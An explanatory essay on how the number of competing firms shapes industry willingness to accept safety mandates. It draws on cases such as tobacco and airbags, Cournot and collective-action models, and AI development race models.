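# How the number of frontier AI competitors affects industry willingness to accept safety mandates

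## What does it mean to accept a safety mandate, and how are competitors counted?

A safety mandate is a legally binding rule that requires firms to take, or pay for, measures to reduce harm. Companies respond to such rules in very different ways, and governments that want to regulate frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the capability of the strongest ones available) now have a practical reason to understand why. One possible explanation is the number of competitors, since a few firms may accept a common rule that a larger group would oppose.

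Industries have differed in how they respond to safety mandates, and some have reversed their positions. *In Turnaround, Industries Seek Regulations*, a September 2007 New York Times article by Lipton and Harris, described makers of toys, cigarette lighters, antifreeze and all-terrain vehicles asking Washington for federal mandates, some after years of opposing any. Large spinach growers also wanted binding standards after contaminated spinach from one farm sickened nearly 200 people. Producers of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, also went from opposing regulation to supporting it. American carmakers, in a market with very few sellers, held out much longer. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, they waged what the Supreme Court called "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The Detroit companies' share of US sales first fell below half in July 2007,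 according to an analyst cited in The Christian Science Monitor.

Cigarettes are an even more awkward case because firms in the same market took opposite sides. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, backed a bill to put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, opposed the bill, which some called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" (Oneindia, 2007). Both companies faced the same number of competitors, so that number cannot explain why they disagreed. At most, it can help explain the position an industry as a whole ends up taking.

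The usual argument for a mandate starts from an externality, a harm that a firm's activity imposes on people who have no part in its dealings. The neighbours of a chemical plant bear some of the risk of a leak, and the owners do not pay for that risk unless the law makes them. Reducing the harm typically raises production costs, so economists normally assume that firms will oppose such rules, as Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) note in their work on lobbying over product standards. The requests of 2007 are exceptions, and there are enough of them to need explaining.

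### Mandates, codes and promises

A voluntary code is a set of safety rules that firms or their trade association adopt without any legal duty to do so. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, use "regulation" only for restraints that government imposes and call the rest self-regulation. Firms can use a code to prevent a mandate. Lyon and Maxwell quote the technical director of an American appliance makers' association: "The alternative to government regulation is judicious self-regulation." An industry with an admirable code may still be resisting a law, so the code cannot count as acceptance of one.

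A promise by a single firm is weaker still, because the firm can drop it when it becomes expensive and its rivals remain free to do as they like. A code covers the members who sign it, but not outsiders. American makers of all-terrain vehicles ran into this problem when cheaper Chinese machines, some with inadequate brakes, took market share without meeting the industry's voluntary standards. The head of their trade body told Lipton and Harris what a law would add: "When you move from voluntary to mandatory you give the government policing power".

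A safety mandate can require a company to fit a device, pass a test, publish a risk assessment or compensate victims. A company might happily accept one of these duties while spending heavily to stop another, so saying that it "supports regulation" means little unless we know which mandate it supports.

### Welcoming, resisting and shaping

A firm can support a proposed mandate, oppose it or try to shape it. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, uses similar categories for environmental politics (hedging is close to shaping) and adds a fourth for firms that do not get involved.

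A firm can rank three outcomes: no mandate, the mandate as proposed, and an amended version. A firm that welcomes the mandate prefers the proposal to no mandate. A firm that resists prefers no mandate to either version, and acts on that preference. The preferences of a firm that tries to shape the mandate are harder to infer, because two firms may request identical amendments for different reasons. One may prefer the amended version to no mandate, while the other would rather have no mandate but expects to lose and wants the mildest text it can get. Acceptance is weaker than welcome, because a firm can accept a rule it dislikes once it would rather comply than keep fighting.

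Rankings are invisible, but conduct leaves traces.

| Conduct | Welcoming | Resisting | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Backs a named bill in its current text | Disputes the harm, the cost or the agency's authority | Backs a law on stated conditions |
| Amendments sought | Few, or ones that tighten the duties | Ones that empty the rule or postpone it indefinitely | Exemptions, longer deadlines, an override of state laws |
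| Money | Lobbying for passage | Lobbying for defeat, sometimes through other groups | Lobbying over particular clauses |
| Lawsuits | None, or intervention on the regulator's side | Suits to strike down the whole rule | Suits over particular provisions |
| Compliance | Prompt and full | Delay or refusal | The cheapest route that the text allows |

Philip Morris would be classified differently at different times. It joined other tobacco companies in fighting the FDA's claim to authority up to the Supreme Court, but from February 2000 it sought regulation by the same agency. When a draft bill that year left out federal preemption (a national law's override of state laws) for certain damages claims, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill" (Barker 2009, *Thank You for Regulating*). The threat is unusually informative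 because it ranks having no law above having a law without the preemption clause.

Lawmakers negotiated the later bill at length, trying to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2008). Congress passed a version in 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical assessment of that law, points to its override of state product standards and to its requirement that regulators weigh "technical achievability" before acting. Philip Morris's support was real, but the company had spent years influencing the text.

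Compliance deserves more attention than it usually gets, because firms can keep shaping a rule after they have failed to prevent it. According to the LSU Law Center's timeline of the airbag dispute, the rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, and they planned to fit belts that owners could disconnect, which was legal. The Reagan administration cited that plan in 1981 as its reason for withdrawing the rule, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that it had not properly justified the withdrawal.

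Requests for delay are more ambiguous. In 2007, toymakers asked for compulsory safety testing before sale. Congress passed a product-safety law in 2008, and manufacturers soon asked to postpone its lead rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *New delay sought in lead rules*. The toymakers may still have been sincere, because the law covered much more than toys and some of the loudest complaints came from makers of children's clothing.

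### Why a statement of support is weak evidence

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also easy for a firm to make. In 2021 a Greenpeace activist recorded an Exxon lobbyist saying that support for a carbon tax gave the company a "talking point" about something that was "not going to happen", according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). Exxon's chief executive answered that the comments in no way represented the company's position, according to The Hill's *Exxon lobbyist concedes company fought 'against some of the science'*. Whether or not the lobbyist described Exxon's position accurately, a company risks little by endorsing a rule that has no chance of passing, even one it privately opposes.

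Support can be just as misleading when a rule is almost certain to pass. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) examines business support for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, in light of a wider pattern in which businesses endorse welfare measures shortly before they become law. These firms may be accepting one measure to avoid a worse one. Broockman proposes tracking how a company's stated position changes as the political situation changes. A company that starts supporting a rule only once the rule has enough votes to pass is probably responding to those votes.

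Stated opposition can also mislead. Barker reports that Philip Morris publicly criticised two early FDA bills while privately rallying support for them, so as not to seem to dictate terms to Congress. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of internal documents released through litigation, describes companies preparing for regulation while publicly resisting it. Philip Morris also concealed opposition. In Massachusetts, it worked against an ingredient-disclosure rule through trade associations and other businesses, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*. In 2000, a vice president of the company said that he could imagine an appropriate way to regulate tobacco, but added that the company "had no intention of giving up its suit" against the FDA, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Would Support FDA Regulation*. His remark about the lawsuit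 better reflected what the company was doing at the time.

Spending records are better evidence than statements, but they can be hard to interpret. American lobbying disclosures name the subject of the lobbying but often omit whether the firm was for or against it. Macedoni and Weinberger had to train a machine-learning classifier on hand-labelled reports before they could sort more than 20,000 of them, and it was 86 to 87 percent accurate. In one of their examples, a filing contained the word "support", but the firm was supporting a resolution to cancel an environmental agency's finding on greenhouse gases. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* also cautions that much of the money goes unreported or passes through trade associations. The most persuasive evidence is a firm spending its own money to pass a specific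 text while that text might become law.

### Counting the competitors

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will respond to its decisions. If two airlines serve a route, for example, neither can raise its fares without thinking about what the other will do. Similarly, a company in an oligopoly that holds back a product for safety testing has to consider whether its rivals will wait too.

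The obvious measure of "few" is a plain count, and it can mislead. Suppose that four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The effective number of competitors is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

By this measure the market is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 firms of equal size. Four equal firms would give exactly 4, while four firms with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent would give about 1.06, which is close to a monopoly. A plain count would be the same for all three markets. The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities usually calculate with shares in percentage points. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives an example with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the index is 2,600. That corresponds to an effective number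 of 3.8.

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, and *Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of earlier American merger guidelines, justifies this by their greater importance in competition. The same weights may not suit politics, since a firm with a tenth of the market can sue a regulator just as well as one with four tenths. Still, the effective number is a useful correction to a simple count of firms. While Congress was considering the tobacco bill, Philip Morris had about 51 percent of American cigarette sales and Reynolds about 28 percent. The effective number of sellers was therefore between 2.6 and 3.0, however the remaining sales were divided.

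Even this better number leaves out three things that bear on a mandate.

The effective number of competitors can understate the importance of the fringe, the smaller or later firms that compete with the leaders and may fall outside a rule or an agreement. If ten newcomers with 1 percent each join a market of four firms, and the original firms shrink in proportion, the plain count rises from 4 to 14 but the effective number rises only from 3.3 to 4.1. If the rule exempts those ten, or nobody enforces it against them, the leaders may worry about them far more than 4.1 suggests. Philip Morris faced a fringe of low-priced cigarette brands such as Bronco and Roger, which *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, in Convenience Store News, described as unprecedented competition for the company. Philip Morris wanted uniform standards for all manufacturers.

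The figure leaves out possible entrants, since a firm that has not yet sold anything has a market share of zero. How much they matter depends on barriers to entry, the features of a market that keep new firms out. For example, three firms in a market that no one else can enter are in a different position from three that expect a fourth next year.

A mandate on a product can reach foreign producers when they sell into the country, but a mandate on how firms produce is easier to escape. The makers of all-terrain vehicles were counting on the first kind to cover their foreign competitors. Kennard's *Enemy of My Enemy* describes a case of the second kind, in which Noranda Aluminum threatened to move to Mexico if Congress passed a 2009 climate bill, though its competitor Alcoa had long advocated effective climate policy. Rules on how companies train AI models look more like the second kind, so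 a count of frontier developers, already open to dispute, also depends on which countries it includes.

### The question to answer

"One competitor fewer" is also ambiguous when firms differ in size. In the market of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a merger of any two firms leaves three, but the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.9 if the two smallest merge and to 1.9 if the two largest do.

Studies of real mergers provide the closest evidence of what happens when firms combine. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) found that US mergers preceded large and lasting increases in lobbying by the firms and their trade associations. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) compared industries between 1999 and 2017 and found no significant link between an industry's concentration and the share of revenue it spent on lobbying. These results can both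 be true because the first study tracks firms through mergers, while the second compares whole industries. But both measure how much firms lobby, which doesn't show whether they support or oppose safety laws.

When the number of firms changes, other things tend to change too. A merger can change the surviving firms' compliance costs. A new entrant may bring a profitable substitute for the dangerous product, and a disaster that bankrupts one company may also push lawmakers towards a harsher rule. Any of these could change an industry's position on a mandate even if the number of firms had no effect. The question is therefore whether the industry's position would change if only the number of firms did, which is narrower than whether concentrated industries accept regulation.

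## Why would a firm ask for a rule it could follow on its own?

In a model, the number of firms can change while everything else stays the same, which never happens in a real industry. The simplest suitable model is Cournot competition, which goes back to the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and their total output determines the price they all receive.

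The model helps answer this question only if it separates two costs of a safety measure. The unilateral cost is what a firm loses by adopting the measure while its rivals do not, and the common cost is what it loses when all its rivals must adopt it too. A firm can always do more than the law requires, so if it asks for a law instead, the gap between these two costs is a likely reason.

### The two costs, worked out

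Suppose that N identical firms face a price of 100 minus their total output, and that each unit costs 40 to make. A firm that makes one more unit gains the margin on that unit, which is the price minus 40. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1 on everything the firm sells, which costs it about as much as its output, q. It stops expanding when the two effects cancel out:

q = price − 40

Each firm's margin equals its output, q, so its profit is q². With N firms, the price is 100 − Nq and the unit cost is 40, which gives q = 60/(N + 1). Two firms make 20 units each and earn 400 each, while five firms make 10 units each and earn 100 each.

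If the law requires every firm to adopt a safety measure that costs 6 per unit, the unit cost rises to 46 and each firm produces 54/(N + 1), which is 90 percent of its earlier output. Profit is proportional to the square of output, and 0.9² is 0.81, so each firm loses 19 percent of its profit regardless of N.

If one firm adopts the measure alone, it sells at the same price as its rivals but its margin is 6 smaller, so it makes 6 fewer units than each of them. Each rival makes 66/(N + 1) units and the safer firm makes (60 − 6N)/(N + 1), which is 1 − N/10 of its earlier output. Its profit falls to (1 − N/10)² of its earlier level.

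| Number of firms | Profit per firm, no measure | Profit under a mandate | Profit if adopting alone | Common cost | Unilateral cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 324 | 256 | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 225 | 182 | 110 | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 100 | 81 | 25 | 19% | 75% |
| 10 | 30 | 24 | 0 | 19% | 100% |

The difference comes from how much of the cost customers pay. With five firms, a mandate raises the price by 5, so the firms recover most of the 6. A firm that acts alone raises the price by only 1. Its rivals get the higher price without the higher cost, and each earns 21 percent more than before.

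### Who wants the mandate?

Some firms would adopt the measure even without a law, perhaps because their owners consider the risk of an accident unacceptable. A mandate is worth more to such a firm when it has more rivals. In a market of two, a mandate cuts the firm's loss from 36 percent of its original profit to 19 percent, a saving of 17 percentage points. With five firms the saving is 56 points, and with ten the firm stays in business only with a mandate.

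A firm that would otherwise do nothing compares its full profit with 81 percent of that profit however many rivals it has, so more competitors do not make the mandate more attractive to it.

Most firms are probably somewhere in between. They see some value in a safety measure, such as fewer lawsuits or easier recruitment, and weigh it against the cost. Suppose a firm values the measure at 50 percent of its current profit. With one rival, it would adopt the measure voluntarily, because acting alone would cost it only 36 percent. With four rivals, it would not, because acting alone would cost it 75 percent, but it would still welcome a mandate that costs it 19 percent. The firm wants the mandate in both markets, and the number of rivals affects only whether it would adopt the measure without one. In this model, then, the firm is sincere when it asks the government to require something it could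 already do on its own, even though the request can look hypocritical.

The number of firms can still affect how hard a firm fights the mandate without affecting which side it is on. In absolute terms rather than percentages, the mandate costs each firm 76 when there are two firms, 19 when there are five and less than 6 when there are ten. If defeating it takes a campaign that costs 50, a firm would gain by paying for the campaign alone in a two-firm industry but not in a five-firm one.

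### How much depends on the assumptions?

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the safety measure adds to the cost of every unit. Suppose the measure is instead an annual audit that costs a firm 20 however much it sells. The audit does not change any firm's output, so a firm pays the same 20 whether or not its rivals buy one, and this comparison gives it no reason to ask for a law. The audit takes 5 percent of each firm's profit in a market of two firms, 20 percent in a market of five and 67 percent in a market of ten. More competitors therefore make a mandate with a fixed cost harder to accept. A risk assessment for an AI model is a fixed cost of this kind, because the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model.

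The results also depend heavily on the assumption that all firms sell the same product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a formula for Cournot competition between products that are only partial substitutes. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price by half as much as the firm's own extra unit does, the unilateral cost in the example falls to 25 percent with two firms, 41 percent with five and 64 percent with ten. The common cost stays at 19 percent. The gap still widens as firms are added, but much more slowly. At the other extreme, if firms with identical products compete on price, a single cheaper rival can take every customer from the safer firm, and further rivals make no difference.

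The model also assumes that a mandate binds every firm. Exempting one firm out of five would raise the loss of the other four from 19 to 36 percent. Weak enforcement has a similar effect, and there is good evidence on it from another industry.

### Strict garages lose customers

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which licensed private garages carry out. A garage that fails a car may annoy a customer who would otherwise have come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, and found that failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year.

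Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so the change amounts to about one in a hundred of those cars. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.09 points, with controls for area, year, mileage, and the car's model and age. The first nearby competitor had the largest effect, and the predicted pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

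Areas with many garages could differ in other ways, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Stations that police departments, utilities and other organisations ran only for their own vehicles had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on test results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

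The best evidence comes from a difference in how the test treated older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's stored codes, but some sensors then read "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two such sensors on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which made the older cars easier to pass fraudulently. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

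These garages were already under a mandate. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, yet an honest garage could still lose business to a dishonest one nearby, because the rule had not made both bear the same cost. This suggests that a firm seeking a mandate for protection from less careful rivals should also want inspectors, and that a request for a law without enforcement is less convincing.

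I would not expect the effect to carry over everywhere, though.

 

The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price, and their customers wanted the violation, unlike buyers of most products. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure instead tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. A theoretical model by Thanassoulis, an economist at Warwick Business School, gives a mixed answer. Markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new entrants by finding niches. This is consistent with a firm losing less by acting alone when its product is only a partial substitute for its rivals' products.

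### When safety saves money

Competition can encourage safety if accidents cost the firm more than prevention does. If the measure in the Cournot example saves 6 per unit instead of costing 6, a firm that adopts it alone raises its profit by 44 percent in a market of two firms and by 125 percent in a market of five. If every firm adopts it, each firm's profit rises by 21 percent in both markets. More competition therefore increases the advantage of adopting a profitable precaution alone, as it does the penalty for adopting an unprofitable one. A firm in this position doesn't need a mandate and would prefer that its rivals not be subject to one.

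Tsoy's model applies this reasoning to companies that use AI. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the firms lose reputation or face fines, and they can reduce these losses by paying for more safety training. Each firm invests more in this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of its reward is business taken from the others.

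As the number of competitors rises, each firm sells less and has less to gain from a lower unit cost, so its own investment falls or stays the same. The provider's investment tends to rise because one improvement benefits more customers. Combined investment falls at first and grows only once there are many firms.

Tsoy's competitors are the travel agencies, though, and the company most like a frontier developer is the provider. In the basic setup, the provider has no liability for accidents and may underinvest in safety because the fees it negotiates do not capture the full benefit of a safer model. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. It gives a reason to expect competing businesses to want chatbots that behave well, but offers little insight into whether developers would prevent a disaster that mostly harms other people.

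### When being first matters more than price

Safety measures often take time as well as money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If the first company to finish takes most of the reward, even a test that is cheap to run can cost a developer a lot of money by delaying its model.

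*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

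A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care who wins.

Start with the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but the team only bears that extra risk if it wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

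s = μ / (e × n)

whenever that is below 1, and full safety otherwise. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten.

A mandate affects competitors very differently here than in the Cournot market. Suppose a rule forces every team to choose full safety. Each team still has a 1/n chance of winning, but the prize always survives. With the same numbers, the rule doubles each team's expected payoff for two teams and multiplies it by five for five teams. Even a team that would take hardly any precautions on its own wants the rule, and wants it more as the number of rivals grows, because the disaster would destroy the prize.

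Extra teams do not always add risk. Armstrong and colleagues write that adding teams strictly increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but their formula gives a risk of zero as long as μ is at least e × n. If capability matters enough compared with cutting corners, another team can join the race without making it less safe.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56 to 72 percent if μ = 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent if μ = 5. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version, and a low-capability team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

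The model is crude because it assumes that the race happens once, that the losers' precautions do not matter, and that nobody can respond to a rival's moves during the race. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

### What the newer race models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe when AGI is reached rises. Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works,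 that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita argues in the same article that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a call for regulation need not be public-spirited. Acting alone can also have some effect in the model, because if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too.

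How far rivals would slow is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. When one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that set the same pace for all three would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab slowing on its own achieves about 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk.

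A small act of restraint by one lab is also more likely to make its rivals slow down, rather than speed up, when there are fewer labs. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize, divided by the value a lab would have without it, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the value a lab would have without it, and with five, more than 15 times.

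Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to it, so the comparison is more useful than the individual figures. In the model, each lab bears only a share of the danger its speed creates. Each additional rival shrinks that share and gives the lab another competitor to take the prize from.

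Gan's payoff formula can also be used to calculate how much each lab would gain from a common pace. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, a common pace would multiply the expected value of a lab's final stake, compared with racing, by about 1.8 with two labs, 3.3 with three and 4.4 with four. Because the gain grows with the number of labs, more competitors could make a mandate more welcome. But if the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the figure for three labs is only about 1.2. How dangerous a lab thinks its work is can therefore matter more than whether it has one rival or three. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way, which could change how they feel about a delay of several years.

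Even the claim that more labs race harder depends on an assumption about how much danger each lab adds. The main version of Gan's model holds the industry's total danger constant at a given pace, so each lab's share shrinks as labs are added. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the incentive to race peaks at three labs and is about the same with five as with two. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

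A firm's position in the race may matter as well as the number of rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study with human participants, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Two industries with the same number of firms could therefore behave differently if one has a close race and the other has a clear leader with followers far behind.

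Firms that can observe and respond to each other might not need a mandate at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk losing everything whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows.

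The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, both firms earn more when they both race than when they both pace, so they would have good reason to oppose a rule that slowed them down. If the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, while pacing can hold without any law. In between, either pattern can persist. Both firms would earn more from pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that keeps racing. A firm therefore has most reason to ask for a rule in this middle range, even though it could in principle follow the rule on its own.

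Pacing in that range depends on the threat that if one firm breaks away, the other will start racing too. The threat is weaker when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it, and find that a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react. Past a certain delay, breaking away becomes too tempting and pacing collapses, even with only two firms.

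## Do a few firms find it easier to agree, and do they agree on more safety or less?

Two firms that each slow down for as long as the other does are keeping an agreement, even if they have never discussed it. Rivals can also agree to write a safety code, pay for a campaign for or against a law, or hold back a safety device that none of them wants to sell. Economic theory mostly supports the idea that a small group finds it easier to agree, with some important exceptions. The theory is much less clear about what the group will agree to do.

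### Who pays for the campaign?

A law that helps an industry helps every firm in it, including firms that did nothing to get it passed. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, calls such a benefit a collective good and argues that a firm will pay the full cost itself if its own share of the benefit is larger.

Suppose winning a fight over a bill is worth 100 to an industry and the campaign costs 15. With five equal firms, each gains 20, so any one of them would profit even from paying for the whole campaign. With ten equal firms, each gains only 10, so none will pay for it alone. But if one of the ten has 40 percent of the market and benefits in proportion, it gains 40 and will pay.

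The outcome here depends on the size of the largest firm, which the effective number of competitors can hide. If one firm has 40 percent and the other nine divide the remaining 60 percent equally, the effective number is 5, the same as for five equal firms. Yet if the campaign cost 30, the firm with 40 percent would still pay for it, while none of the five equal firms would.

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member is willing to pay alone. Ten equal firms are an "intermediate" group. Two of them could split the cost of 15 and each come out 2.5 ahead, but each would rather be one of the eight that pay nothing, and Olson's theory does not predict what will happen. With a hundred equal firms, each benefits by only 1, so more than 15 would have to contribute, and nobody would notice if one of them stopped. Olson expects such a group to act only if its members are forced to contribute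 or get something separate in return for their dues.

Even a privileged group buys too little of what would benefit it. If another lobbyist costs 3 and brings the industry 5, the group should hire one, but the firm that gets 40 percent of the benefit gains only 2 and won't. The smaller firms also benefit from whatever the large firm pays for, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

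All of this applies whether firms lobby for regulation or against it. Philip Morris was large enough to find it worthwhile to lobby alone, and it did so on both sides.

Olson also points out that companies want as few market rivals and as many political allies as possible. Another contributor to a lobbying campaign takes nothing away from the others, but a firm that stays out of an agreement to limit competition can take business from those that join. In the Cournot market with five firms, each earns 100 when they compete and would earn 180 if all five restricted output together. If one stays out, it earns 400 and the other four earn 100 each, the same as without an agreement.

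A costly safety code is like an agreement to restrict output, because firms that don't join can undersell those that do. A campaign for a mandate doesn't have this problem, so an industry with too many firms to maintain a code might still manage to lobby for a law, especially if one of the firms is large.

### How repeated dealings hold an agreement together

An agreement that no court will enforce can still last if a firm that breaks it would lose more later than it gains now. The standard calculation assumes N identical firms that sell the same product and compete on price. They agree on a high price and split a total profit of 100 a year equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes almost the entire 100 for one year. The others then permanently cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

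Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next year. A patient firm has a δ close to 1. Keeping the agreement is worth

(100/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/N) / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth 100, so a firm keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. A δ of 0.90 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 percent, so even ten firms could meet the threshold if they detected cheating within a year. If detection took two years, an interest rate of 10 percent would give a δ of 0.83, which is enough for five firms but not for six. If detection took one year but the business had a 30 percent chance of ending each year, the same interest rate would give a δ of 0.64, and the agreement could hold between two firms but not among three.

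The formula holds only under strong assumptions. Every firm can supply the whole market, cheating eventually becomes visible, no newcomer enters, and firms are willing to ruin their own profits to punish a cheat. Meeting the threshold only makes an agreement possible, so patient firms may still compete.

In a Cournot market, the threshold rises more slowly with the number of firms because a firm that cheats cannot take every customer, and firms still make a profit after the agreement fails. A safety agreement works differently. Suppose the firms in the earlier example promise to adopt the measure that costs 6 per unit, and lawmakers will impose one costing 12 per unit on all of them if any firm breaks the promise. Each firm keeps 81 percent of its original profit under the agreement and would keep 64 percent under the harsher law. But a firm that skips the measure for a year while the others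 adopt it earns 121 percent of its original profit with two firms in the market, 196 percent with five and 361 percent with ten.

| Number of firms | Threshold, agreement on price | Threshold, agreement on output (Cournot) | Threshold, safety agreement under threat of a harsher law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

In this example, the safety agreement is the hardest to keep at every industry size. The threat of a harsher law is the same for all three industries, but the temptation to cheat grows with each added rival.

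Selten, in *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), models a Cournot market in which firms have formal opportunities to cooperate, and finds that five is the dividing line between few and many. Smaller groups maximise their joint profit, while larger ones are likely to compete. This result depends on identical firms, straight-line cost and demand curves, and particular rules for making agreements, so there is little reason to expect a sudden change when a fifth company enters a real industry.

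### Is it the number or the temptation?

Experimenters have tested how the number of firms affects collusion by paying people to run imaginary firms in a Cournot market, usually with the same group playing for many rounds. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) reports that Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) found more collusive output in markets with two firms than in markets with four. It also reports that Horstmann and colleagues later found collusion fell as the number of firms rose from two to three and from three to four.

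Adding a player makes coordination harder, but it also changes how much the group gains by cooperating and how much one player gains by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas separated these effects in an experiment with 360 participants, who played 20 rounds with the same partners. In the ordinary version, a player's profit depended on the total output of the others. In an adjusted version, it depended on their average output, which kept the rewards for cooperating and cheating the same in groups of two, three and four.

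The ordinary version reproduced the familiar result, with groups of four producing 30 percent more than theory predicts for self-interested players and pairs producing only 2 percent more. In the adjusted version, groups of all three sizes produced within 2 percent of the predicted amount, and neither output nor profit differed significantly across group sizes.

So on average, the pairs in the ordinary version weren't really restricting output. They looked more cooperative because the groups of four competed so hard. Group size still affected individual choices in the adjusted version, where players chose collusive outputs in 5.8 of the 20 rounds in pairs and only 3.0 in groups of four. The pairs' choices also varied more toward competitive outputs, so the averages came out the same.

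Another possible cause is focality, the pull of options that stand out, such as round numbers. Hanaki and Masiliūnas reversed the labels on the output scale for half the players in the adjusted version, and this affected collusion more than the number of firms did.

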